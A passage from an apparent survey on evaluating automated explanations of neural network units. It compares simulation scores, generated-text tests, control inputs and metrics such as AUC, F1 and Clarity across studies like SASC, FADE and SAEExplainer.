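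Scores from different layers are comparable only after allowing for the random baseline. With Paco labels, INVERT scored 0.50 in the first block, where random labels scored 0.48, and 0.28 in the last, where random labels scored 0.13. INVERT was therefore barely better than chance in the first block and clearly better in the last, even though its raw score fell. This agrees with Kopf and colleagues, who found worse results in lower layers.

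Bouanani and colleagues, who include several members of the SemanticLens team, later dropped the comparison with a list. They divide a neuron's average activation on generated pictures by its highest activation on any real image in their dataset. A score of 1 means the generated pictures activate the neuron as strongly, on average, as the real image that activates it most. For a ResNet101 neuron that responds to scenery with several trees, the label "natural forest setting" scored 0.25, "outdoor scene" 0.13 and "cedar of Lebanon" 0.07, so labels that were too broad or too narrow scored lower.

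Bouanani and colleagues report this score together with AUC and a correlation on real images. This fits the advice of Oikarinen and colleagues not to rely on AUC or MAD alone, because neither changes when many inputs that fit the label are missing from the test set. The team's own method did best on activation by generated pictures, but another method, Linear Explanations, had the higher correlation on real images, at 27.6% against 24.2% with the basic list of labels. The team explains that their method finds labels that activate a neuron strongly, while the labels from Linear Explanations may fit the neuron's whole range of activation better.

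## Sentences written from a neuron's description

A year before CoSy, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on generated text in much the same way in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on any "text module", a function that takes in text and returns one number. A neuron in a language model can be treated as a text module if the tester averages its activations over a passage.

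### SASC and its artificial modules

SASC first runs the three-word phrases of a corpus through the module. It picks 30 at random from the 50 with the highest responses and asks GPT-3 what they have in common, which yields five candidate explanations. GPT-3 then writes ten short texts related to each candidate and ten unrelated ones. Each candidate gets a score:

score = (mean response to related text − mean response to unrelated text) / σ

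SASC scores each candidate explanation by taking the module's average response to related texts, subtracting its average response to unrelated texts, and dividing by σ, the standard deviation of its responses to the corpus. If related texts average 5, unrelated texts average 2 and σ is 2, the score is 1.5. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score. The formula is close to CoSy's MAD, but in SASC the generator also writes the unrelated texts.

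To test this method, the team built 54 modules whose correct explanations they knew. Each module has a keyphrase, such as "sarcasm", "evacuation" or "math", and returns a higher number for text closer to it in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. The team also ran a baseline that uses GPT-3's summary without scoring it. The table shows how often each version recovered the keyphrase.

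| Setting | SASC | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the module's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Heavy noise added to the module's responses | 68% | 46% |

Scoring on generated text therefore added 13 points in the first two settings and 22 in the third. The third gain overstates the benefit, because the team added noise only while SASC was collecting phrases and used clean responses for scoring. The choice of generator mattered little. Recovery in the first setting was 85% when LLaMA-2 wrote the texts instead of GPT-3.

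An explanation mostly counted as "recovered" if it got the topic right. A keyword search made the first judgement, and a person corrected its errors. The search accepted any explanation containing "abortion" for the module built on "pro-life", and any containing "grammar" for "ungrammatical". The modules are also an easier test than real neurons because their response changes gradually with how close a text is in meaning to the keyphrase. A real neuron may activate on one word but not on the word closest to it in meaning, and results from the 54 modules don't show whether generated text would reveal that.

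Singh and colleagues also scored explanations of 31 units from BERT, an older language model, that people had already described by hand. SASC's explanation beat the human one 61% of the time, but SASC had chosen its explanation by that same score. For one unit, the human description was "Numerical values" and SASC's was "numbers", yet they scored −0.21 and −0.08, meaning that text about numbers activated the unit slightly less than unrelated text did. Both descriptions may be wrong, or GPT-3 may have written about numbers without using the numerals that the unit responds to, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

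### An explanation that can be wrong in two ways

Huang and colleagues checked their sentences by hand and also looked for activations that the explanation does not cover. They treat an explanation as the set of strings that fit it. The explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no string outside it. A Type I error is a string that fits the explanation but does not activate the neuron, and a Type II error is a string that activates the neuron but does not fit. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", "2001" is a Type I error if the neuron stays inactive on it, and "pizza" is a Type II error if it activates the neuron.

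Generated sentences test for Type I errors. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5 listed 20 words, including "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect", and then put each word into a sentence, such as "Time management is key to achieving success in any endeavor." The tester records the neuron's activation at the listed word, using the highest activation if the word spans several tokens.

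The corpus search tests for Type II errors by having GPT-3.5 judge which of the tokens that activate the neuron fit the explanation. One prompt lists 20 words and asks which are related to colour. GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue", and left out words such as "phoenix", "grandchildren" and "north". The team removed wrong and ambiguous sentences before scoring.

They applied the test to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. By their count, about 1,700 of these explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI says an explanation with such a score "accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". In a random sample of 300 of them, the averages were 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). So even among the best-rated explanations, about a third of the sentences that should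 have activated the neuron according to the explanation did not.

Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did carry real information. Many errors also look like near misses:

| Explanation | Activates the neuron | Fits, but does not activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Color-related words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" |
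| The word "most" and words of comparison | "most people" | "most talented" |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" |

The recall figure needs more care than the precision figure because its denominator, the number of activating sentences in the test set, depends on how many corpus sentences the tester adds. Suppose 13 of 20 generated sentences activate a neuron, and the tester adds 13 activating corpus sentences that do not fit the explanation. Recall is then 0.50. If the tester adds 26 instead, recall falls to 0.33, although neither the neuron nor the explanation has changed. A recall of 0.50 therefore does not mean that the explanations cover half of what activates these neurons in ordinary text.

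Individual Type II errors are still informative. A neuron described as responding to days of the week also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to activate on days that did not follow "on". The team inspected 100 explanations with Type II errors and found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of the described concept, such as "above" for an explanation about "below". For a neuron supposedly about small or minor changes, they wrote matched pairs of sentences in which the pandemic had a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, and both versions produced similar activations. In most cases, though, the extra activations were unrelated to the explanation and formed a coherent concept of their own.

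### Why a high simulation score did not help

Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.01. A score of 0.95 is therefore no reason to trust an explanation more than one with a score of 0.82. The sample can't show whether simulation scores are worthless overall, because every neuron in it scored between 0.8 and 1, and a measure that is informative over its whole range can look useless within a narrow band. Huang and colleagues tested no low-scoring explanations, so their result doesn't show whether an explanation that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.1.

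The stronger argument is their example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that says "2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five top excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones, so only a random excerpt containing "2001" can reveal the error. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If a random excerpt contains "2001" with probability p = 0.001, five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one "2001". A tester would need about 3,000 excerpts to raise that chance to 95%. If the sentences are written from the explanation and half of them contain "2001", five sentences give a 97% chance, and precision approaches 0.5 as more sentences are tested.

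The simulation score can stay high even when a random excerpt shows that the explanation is wrong. Suppose each excerpt has 64 tokens, the neuron is equally active on each "2000", and one random excerpt contains "2001". The simulator then predicts activity on six of 640 tokens and is right about five. The correlation is 0.91, which still counts as a very good explanation. It would fall below 0.8 only if "2001" appeared in at least three of the five random excerpts.

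Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in a broader test. They took correct labels for a concept and doubled the number of positive labels by adding random inputs. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, so a usable score should drop. Correlation computed on a uniform sample of inputs dropped for 99.9% of real units, but when half the sample consisted of top-activating inputs, it dropped for only 60%. They say this explains the result of Huang and colleagues. The weakness therefore comes from the sampling rather than from correlation itself. EleutherAI similarly notes that, for its "stop" feature, a simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still get a high correlation.

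Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the opposite, deleting half of the correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The mixed sample did better here, with scores dropping for 88% of units. Tests on generated text have the reverse bias, so the corpus search matters in Huang and colleagues' design. F1 combines both halves and passed both checks.

Results from 2026 add to the case against simulation scores. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, which lists each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, though it uses neither the text nor the explanation. GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule, but much of the score comes from predicting which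 excerpts are active at all. Explanations still matter, since another simulator scored 0.197 with the right ones and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a feature keeps its score when the pipeline draws different activating examples at random. They tested about 250 SAE features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so 1 would mean that a new draw changes nothing. For simulation the estimates were −0.02 and −0.05, which in practice means zero. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. If GPT-2 XL's scores are anywhere near as unstable, they could hardly have correlated with F1, whatever the merits of the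 explanations.

### Three objections to the test

An explanation can arguably score poorly just because ordinary English is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues take "between 2000 and 2003" to include 2000 and 2003, but concede in a footnote that usage varies. A neuron that activates on exactly 2001 and 2002 has a precision of 0.5 on their reading and 1 if the endpoints are excluded. GPT-4 often writes explanations in the form "a general concept, specifically a narrower one", which causes the same problem on a larger scale. If an explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it is unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

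Removing ambiguous sentences helps, but somebody must still decide which sentences are ambiguous. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language instead. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *Semantic Regexes*. Their notation distinguishes an exact string, a word in all its forms, and a category of meaning. It can restrict each to a context or chain them together, for example to describe a political title followed by a surname. On features of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, text generated from these expressions separated from random text at least as well as text generated from ordinary descriptions. The expressions were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. The notation makes clear whether "color" means the word or the category, but a language model still has to judge whether "magenta" or "transparent"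 belongs to the category.

The activation threshold of zero is also open to challenge. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest activations, so it may seem unfair to count a very weak activation on an unrelated word as an error, and doing so could well have lowered recall. However, a higher threshold could not have raised precision, because it could only turn hits into misses. For these sentences, 0.64 is therefore the highest precision that any threshold of zero or above could give.

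Huang and colleagues also used extra sentences to train a simple classifier that learned the best threshold for each neuron. This raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.60, but it also raised the F1 of randomly chosen explanations from 0.00 to 0.29, so some of the gain probably has nothing to do with the explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one threshold that works well for all neurons, and scores that use the full range of activations did somewhat better in their comparison. The choice of threshold may change the exact figures, but it does not explain the poor result.

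The last objection is that GPT-3.5 wrote some invalid sentences. Most of these came from explanations about spelling, such as words containing a certain prefix. For these explanations, the team wrote a program that uses regular expressions (patterns of characters) to check whether a string fits. Spelling is the only kind of explanation that a program can check with certainty, so the generator's weakness there is easy to fix.

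Spelling was also not the main cause of failure. Explanations based on the form of words had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for all the others, so dropping the spelling cases would have slightly lowered the measured precision of GPT-4's explanations. A few overlooked errors would make little difference too. If 5% of the remaining sentences were invalid and none of those activated the neuron, the corrected precision would be 0.67.

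### Newer models

These 2023 results cover GPT-4's first attempts to explain a model from 2019. Most current work is on SAE features instead of neurons, and better models write both the explanations and the test sentences. The observational test was half of the paper by Huang and colleagues, who also tested whether the neurons influence what the model writes.

Later work supports their suspicion that one description is often too few. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a method that sorts a neuron's activating texts into five groups and describes each group separately. One GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning, received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. On generated sentences, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.85, and the mean across all five was 0.65. With descriptions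 swapped between neurons at random, the best of five still had a mean of 0.65, and the mean across all five was 0.52. About 0.13 of the best description's advantage over guessing may therefore come from choosing the best of five.

*SAEExplainer* gives the closest comparison on newer models. One of its measures, generative accuracy, tests whether a language model can use an explanation to write texts that trigger the feature. The table shows this accuracy for explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and the paper's own system, which was trained on activations from generated text. The GPT-4o-mini explanations are the defaults on Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

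| Model and layer | Default | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first layer tested | 21.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, second layer tested | 27.8% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first layer tested | 33.9% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second layer tested | 27.9% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, first layer tested | 37.6% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, second layer tested | 16.2% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

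These figures are not comparable with the precision of 0.64, because the team tested SAE features instead of neurons and did not select those with high simulation scores. In the table, a stronger explainer usually helped a lot, though GPT-5 did slightly worse than the defaults in one layer of Gemma-2-27B. Even the best explanations scored below 60% in every layer.

One of the failures has the same form as "2000 and 2001". The default description of a Gemma-2-9B feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A generated sentence about buttons in an HTML template fits this description, but the feature's activation on it was 0. The trained system described the same feature as references to the programming language Dart and its core library. A sentence written from that description produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of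 80.6.

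## Control inputs and the choice of score

An activation of 5 on a generated sentence is good evidence for an explanation if the unit usually outputs 0, and no evidence if it outputs 5 on most sentences. Generated tests therefore need control inputs, which should not trigger the unit if the explanation is right. A tester can take random sentences from a corpus as controls or have a language model write them. Both the choice of controls and the formula that turns the two sets of activations into a score affect which mistakes the test can find.

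### Controls written by a language model

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested each feature description on ten sentences written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five should activate the feature, and the other five are neutral sentences that should have nothing to do with the description. A sentence's activation is the highest activation on any of its tokens. A description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average activation than the neutral five, and a method's score is the share of its descriptions that pass.

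To judge such scores, one needs to know how often a random description would pass. If the two sets are similar in length and style, each is equally likely to have the higher average. For a neuron that always outputs some non-zero number, a random description therefore passes half the time. An SAE feature, however, is usually at exactly 0. If it is inactive on all ten sentences, both averages are 0 and the description fails. For a feature that activates on a share q of sentences, a random description passes with probability

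½ × (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)

This is 33% if q is 10%, and 5% if q is 1%.

For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions written from activating excerpts passed 86% of the time. Descriptions written only from the words that a neuron makes more likely in the model's output passed 71% of the time, which is less than halfway from chance to a perfect score. For one set of SAE features in GPT-2 small, the same two kinds of description passed 40% and 6% of the time. If these features activate on only about 1% of sentences, 40% is far above chance and 6% is hardly above it. Pass rates for neurons and SAE features are therefore not comparable.

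Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify. For example, a single sentence can decide the result. Suppose the five activating sentences produce activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and every neutral sentence produces 1. The averages are 2 and 1, so the description passes, although four of its five sentences activated the unit less than any neutral sentence did and the AUC is only 0.2. The team suspects that long descriptions do well on this test because they make a sentence more likely to contain at least one activating token.

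The rule is good enough for comparing methods over thousands of features, which is how the team used it. For a single feature, the same ten sentences allow a much stricter test. There are 252 ways to choose five sentences out of ten, so if all five activating sentences must beat all five neutral ones, a random description passes about once in 252 attempts. (In practice it would pass somewhat more often, because sentences on one topic tend to activate a unit to a similar degree.)

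### Controls from natural text

Puri and colleagues compare asking a model for text without a concept to telling it not to think about pink elephants. Because the prompt has to mention the concept, the concept may slip into the neutral sentences, which lowers the score of a good description. The model may also avoid related concepts. For example, if a unit responds to all animals but the description is "dogs", a model avoiding dogs will probably avoid cats and horses too, so the neutral sentences won't show that the description is too narrow. SASC runs the same risk, because GPT-3 also writes its unrelated texts.

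Random natural sentences sometimes mention cats and horses. They also take little compute, because a tester can run the corpus through the network once and reuse the activations for every unit. Puri and colleagues use their whole test corpus of 5.4 million sentences as controls.

Natural controls still differ in style from the test cases, because people wrote the controls and a model wrote the test cases. Neutral sentences by the same model would remove this difference. A compromise would be to use sentences that the model wrote for other units' descriptions, which have the same style and weren't written to avoid any particular content. Dreyer and colleagues do the equivalent with images, comparing pictures of one label with pictures of the others.

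### Clarity, Responsiveness and Purity

FADE, the evaluation framework of Puri and colleagues, has three scores for what activates a feature and a fourth for steering. The first, Clarity, compares generated sentences with natural controls:

Clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

An AUC of 0.5 gives a Clarity of 0, and an AUC of 1 gives 1. Because of the absolute value, an AUC of 0 also gives 1. The team uses the absolute value to cover features that encode a concept by a lower activation, which earlier methods ignored. But a description whose examples suppress the unit can then score as well as one whose examples activate it. Someone who reads that a neuron responds to French text will expect French text to raise its activation, so a tester should also report whether the AUC was above or below 0.5.

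The absolute value also gives random descriptions an average Clarity above 0. If a neuron's activations vary continuously and the control set is very large, the AUC of m unrelated sentences has a standard deviation of 1/√(12m), or 0.07 for 15 sentences. The average Clarity is then about 0.12, and it would be higher if the sentences shared a topic.

Ties are also a problem because the published formula counts them as losses. A feature that outputs 0 on every input would therefore have an AUC of 0 and a perfect Clarity of 1. The team reports low Clarity for many SAE features, which suggests that its code handles ties differently.

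The other two scores, Responsiveness and Purity, use only natural text. GPT-4o mini rates 500 sentences, 50 of them from among the most activating, by whether each expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The team discards the "partly" group, and Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to the other two. Purity is the average precision when the sentences are ranked from highest to lowest activation. At each sentence that expresses the concept, the tester calculates the share of sentences so far that express it, and then averages these shares.

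Suppose 10 of the 500 sentences express the concept. Another 10 activate the feature more strongly than any of these, and the remaining 480 activate it less strongly than any of them. The AUC is 480/490, or 0.98, so Responsiveness is 0.96. Purity is only 0.33, because the 10 sentences that activate the feature most strongly don't express the concept.

The scores can also differ widely for real features. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "she has three wins under her belt", but its description is just "belt". A model given this description will mostly write about belts that people wear, so Clarity is low. Responsiveness and Purity are high, probably because the 50 sentences that activate the feature most strongly contain the expression, while ordinary belts are rare in the rest of the sample. The test on natural text therefore hardly checks whether the description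 is too broad.

The opposite happened with a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One description, that it responds to names like "Bryson" and "Brianna", did well on Clarity and Responsiveness and had a simulation score of 0.77, but its Purity was close to zero. The neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. A second description, about the word "is", had lower Clarity but much higher Purity.

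The choice of score can change which kind of unit appears easier to describe. The table shows averages for units in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, all described by the same method.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE features, about 16,000 in the layer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE features, about 65,000 in the layer | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

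Neurons have the highest Clarity and the lowest Purity. Puri and colleagues explain that SAE features are narrower, so a slightly imprecise description produces sentences that miss them. The formula may also favour neurons, because text on almost any single topic will shift a neuron's average activation a little, and Clarity counts shifts in either direction.

### Which scores detect a description that is too narrow or too broad

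Oikarinen and colleagues put methods like these into one framework. Every test produces two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other contains labels for whether each input fits the description. A formula turns the two lists into a score. Methods differ in the formula, the choice of inputs and the source of the labels. In a generated test, an input has the label 1 if the generator made it from the description, and 0 if it is a control.

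The formulas give different results for the pets example from earlier, in which a unit activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Overlap (also called intersection over union) is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For "dog", two pictures do both and three do at least one, so the overlap is 0.67. Unlike precision and recall, overlap gives a perfect score only to the correct description. The last column shows how the AUC changes when the test also includes 1,000 pictures without animals, none of which activates the unit. The other three columns stay the same.

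| Description | Precision | Recall | Overlap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.9995 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.999 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The AUC is clearly different for "animal" and "pet" but almost the same for "pet" and "cat", even though "cat" misses two of the three pictures that activate the unit.

Two tests from the discussion of simulation scores check for this on a larger scale. The missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's correct labels, and the extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it drops noticeably (by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units in every test. For some of the scores, the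 table gives the share of real units on which the score dropped.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
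| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |

The team calls this version of AUC "inverse AUC". Only the first five of the 18 scores pass. The team also replaced the random extra labels with those of a real broader category, such as an animal's wider group, and got nearly the same results.

AUC fails because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly one concept, and a share g of all inputs contains it. With correct labels the AUC is 1. If half of the labels are missing, the unlabelled examples count as controls and tie with the labelled ones, so the AUC becomes

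1 − g / (4 − 2g)

This is 0.974 when g is 10% and 0.99975 when g is 0.1%, where the drop is negligible. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable score must pass both tests, but that passing them is not sufficient. In a separate experiment on units whose concepts are known, they measured how consistently each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, while F1 got 0.81, AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70. Precision got 0.80, although it fails the missing-labels test. So a score that fails a test can still be good at rejecting unrelated concepts, which is easier than spotting a description that covers only half of what a unit does.

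### Why generated tests use AUC and MAD anyway

Natural controls come without labels, and some of them contain the concept. Suppose a unit matches its description perfectly, and a tester generates 50 sentences and adds 50,000 natural ones, of which 500 express the concept. The unit activates on 550 sentences, but only the 50 generated ones have the label 1. The overlap is therefore 50/550, or 0.09, which is very low for a perfect description, while the AUC is 0.995. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues consider AUC and MAD reasonable choices for this kind of data, though not as the only evidence.

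However, the AUC would also be 0.995 if the 500 active controls were about something completely different. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to read the active controls.

As a remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues propose measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on labelled natural ones. For the unit that responds equally to submarines and coffee mugs, the AUC was 0.999 for both "submarine" and "submarine or coffee mug". If raters find that half of the natural pictures that activate the unit show submarines, then "submarine" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while the full description has an F1 of 1. Measuring recall on natural inputs alone also avoids the problem in Huang and colleagues' test, where recall depended on the number of corpus sentences.

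Another option is to ignore the prompts and have a model label every input, including the generated ones. This would recover the missing labels and catch invalid generated inputs, but it needs far more judgements and brings back labelling errors for rare concepts.

### What happens when only one kind of score is available

Boggust and colleagues used both kinds of score to compare their notation for describing features with two standard formats for descriptions in ordinary English, one from OpenAI and one from Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI. Each cell gives the average Clarity, based on 50 generated and 50 random texts per feature, followed by the average Purity.

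| SAE features | OpenAI format | EleutherAI format | Semantic regexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, smaller SAE | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, larger SAE | 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 0.59 |

Semantic regexes look much better than the first format and about as good as the second on Clarity alone, but they rank last on Purity alone.

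Boggust and colleagues explain that such disagreements can arise when a description is too broad or too narrow. A description that is too broad does badly on generated text, because some of that text will not activate the feature. One that is slightly too narrow does well, because everything written from it still activates the feature. On existing text, the broad description does better, because the narrow one misses inputs that activate the feature. The results in the table would make sense if many semantic regexes were too narrow. The judging model may also have misread some of them, because it learned the notation from a short summary. But misreadings should have lowered Clarity too, since the same model wrote the test sentences.

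Generated text can expose feature descriptions that are too broad or incomplete. One description gave the category "musician" for a feature that responds to famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift. A test sentence about an unnamed guitarist would reveal that this is too broad. Another description named the days of the week but left out that the feature responds best to days within full sentences. In a user study, 24 AI experts wrote test phrases from descriptions. For this feature, many wrote only a word such as "Monday", which activated it weakly.

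The experts also wrote one near miss for each description. For a feature that responds to "expected to", the ordinary English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation of future events. One participant wrote a sentence about somebody who does not know what "expected to" means. The sentence does not express anticipation, so by that description the feature should have stayed inactive, but it activated strongly. The extra condition was wrong, and random controls would have been very unlikely to test it.

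## What a failed test shows

Suppose a feature's description is "harmful requests", and only three of ten generated requests activate it. The description may be wrong, for instance because the feature responds only to requests about weapons. The generator may have written requests that are not harmful. Or the feature may respond to some harmful requests but not to others just like them. The hit rate is 0.3 in each case, so a tester has to replace or remove one possible cause at a time to find the actual one.

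### Replacing the description

The description is the easiest part to replace. *SAEExplainer* lists descriptions of the same feature from successive stages of the system's training, all scored with the same generator. The table shows two of these features, with their descriptions shortened.

| Feature | Description | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Naval ships and their specifications | 0.0 |
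| | Shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates | 0.8 |
| | Shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HTML tags and their attributes | 0.0 |
| | HTML tags, specifically the opening tag for a table footnote | 0.0 |
| | HTML tags for superscript | 1.0 |

The last description in each group succeeded, so the feature and the generator were working and the first description was wrong. Repeated failure alone is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong. After two failed descriptions of the HTML feature, a tester might have concluded instead that the feature was unreliable.

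Scores on natural text can also help explain a failed test. Puri and colleagues found a feature for "under someone's belt" that had been described as "belt". The description scored badly on generated sentences but well on natural ones, which suggests that it was imprecise. Another feature reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. Its description scored low on both kinds of text, and no short description would fix that.

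### Leaving the description out

Tian and colleagues use a form of precision in which a feature's activating examples replace its description. They define the feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those examples. They argue that SAE features need such a test more than neurons do. A neuron is part of the model, so if it does not fit its description, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation of something in the model, so the feature itself can be defective.

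For each feature, the team searched two million tokens of text and collected 15 short excerpts, each with the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Ten excerpts came from the strongest activations and five from a sample weighted by activation strength. GPT-4.1-mini then read the excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts. The team prompted it to keep whatever the excerpts share and to vary only what varies among them. For a feature that activates on "watermelon", it might write about a recipe for watermelon sorbet or a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

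In preliminary experiments, the team added automated descriptions to the examples in the prompt, and the resulting texts were less likely to activate the feature. They give no figures but, after reading samples, attribute the drop to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. The generator still had the examples, so the descriptions must have made it follow the examples less closely. When a test gives the generator only a description, there are no examples to compensate for that description's flaws.

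The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Average sensitivity was at least 0.85 in the million-feature SAEs that Tian and colleagues studied, whereas generative accuracy in *SAEExplainer* ranged from 16% to 58% for the three sets of descriptions covered earlier. The two studies used different models and selected features differently, so we can't be certain that the descriptions account for the whole gap, but I suspect they account for much of it.

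If texts written from examples activate a feature 90% of the time and texts written from its description activate it 30% of the time, the problem is probably the description. If both rates are 30%, the problem is more likely to be the feature or the generator.

### Which features the study covers

Tian and colleagues tested a feature only if they found at least 15 excerpts that activated it and at least 90% of its shortened excerpts activated it on their own. Without the second requirement, a feature that needs a paragraph of context would fail to activate on short generated texts and be scored as having poor sensitivity.

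The filters exclude rare features and those that depend on long contexts, so the results apply to fairly common and probably simpler features. The second filter removed about 35% of features in a collection of smaller SAEs. In a collection of larger SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, it removed 51% of features from those with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million.

For the main analysis, the team sampled 10,000 features from one of the million-feature SAEs, and 2,061 passed. Most of these had high sensitivity. But 82 of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24. A feature's activating examples can therefore form a clear concept even when the feature misses most new instances of it.

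Ten texts give a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 times. But GPT-4.1-mini wrote all ten texts in answer to one query, so they are not fully independent. If it misread the examples, the same mistake could spoil every text.

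### The human check on the generator

The blind check mentioned earlier suggests that bad texts did not cause the low scores. For features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, judges rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The judges, who included at least one of the authors, could also choose "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

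The raters rated only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. They also saw two sets of controls, 24 real activating texts and 16 texts written for different features, and rated all 16 in the second set weakly related or unrelated.

This largely rules out the generator as the main cause of the failures, because if bad writing had caused most of them, most of the failed texts would have looked worse than the real ones. Even if every text not rated indistinguishable was invalid, the correction would be small. If a feature failed on five of ten texts, about one of those five would be invalid, and excluding it would raise the feature's sensitivity from 0.5 to 5/9, or 0.56.

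But with only 24 real texts, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. The result also describes failures in general, so it cannot rule out the generator as the cause of failure for any particular feature.

The team separately checked whether the generator had copied its examples, because copying would make sensitivity look too high. They measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting only runs that end at the activating token. The table shows how often pairs of texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, and how often they shared one of at least five.

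| Pair of texts | At least 2 tokens | At least 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| One real, one generated | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated | 27.9% | 4.3% |

Long copied passages were slightly rarer than natural repetition between real examples. The generated texts resembled one another more than real examples did, so ten of them provide somewhat less evidence than ten independent tests. Shared wording is also a limited measure of variety, since ten differently worded sentences could all be about watermelon recipes.

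### What the judges could miss

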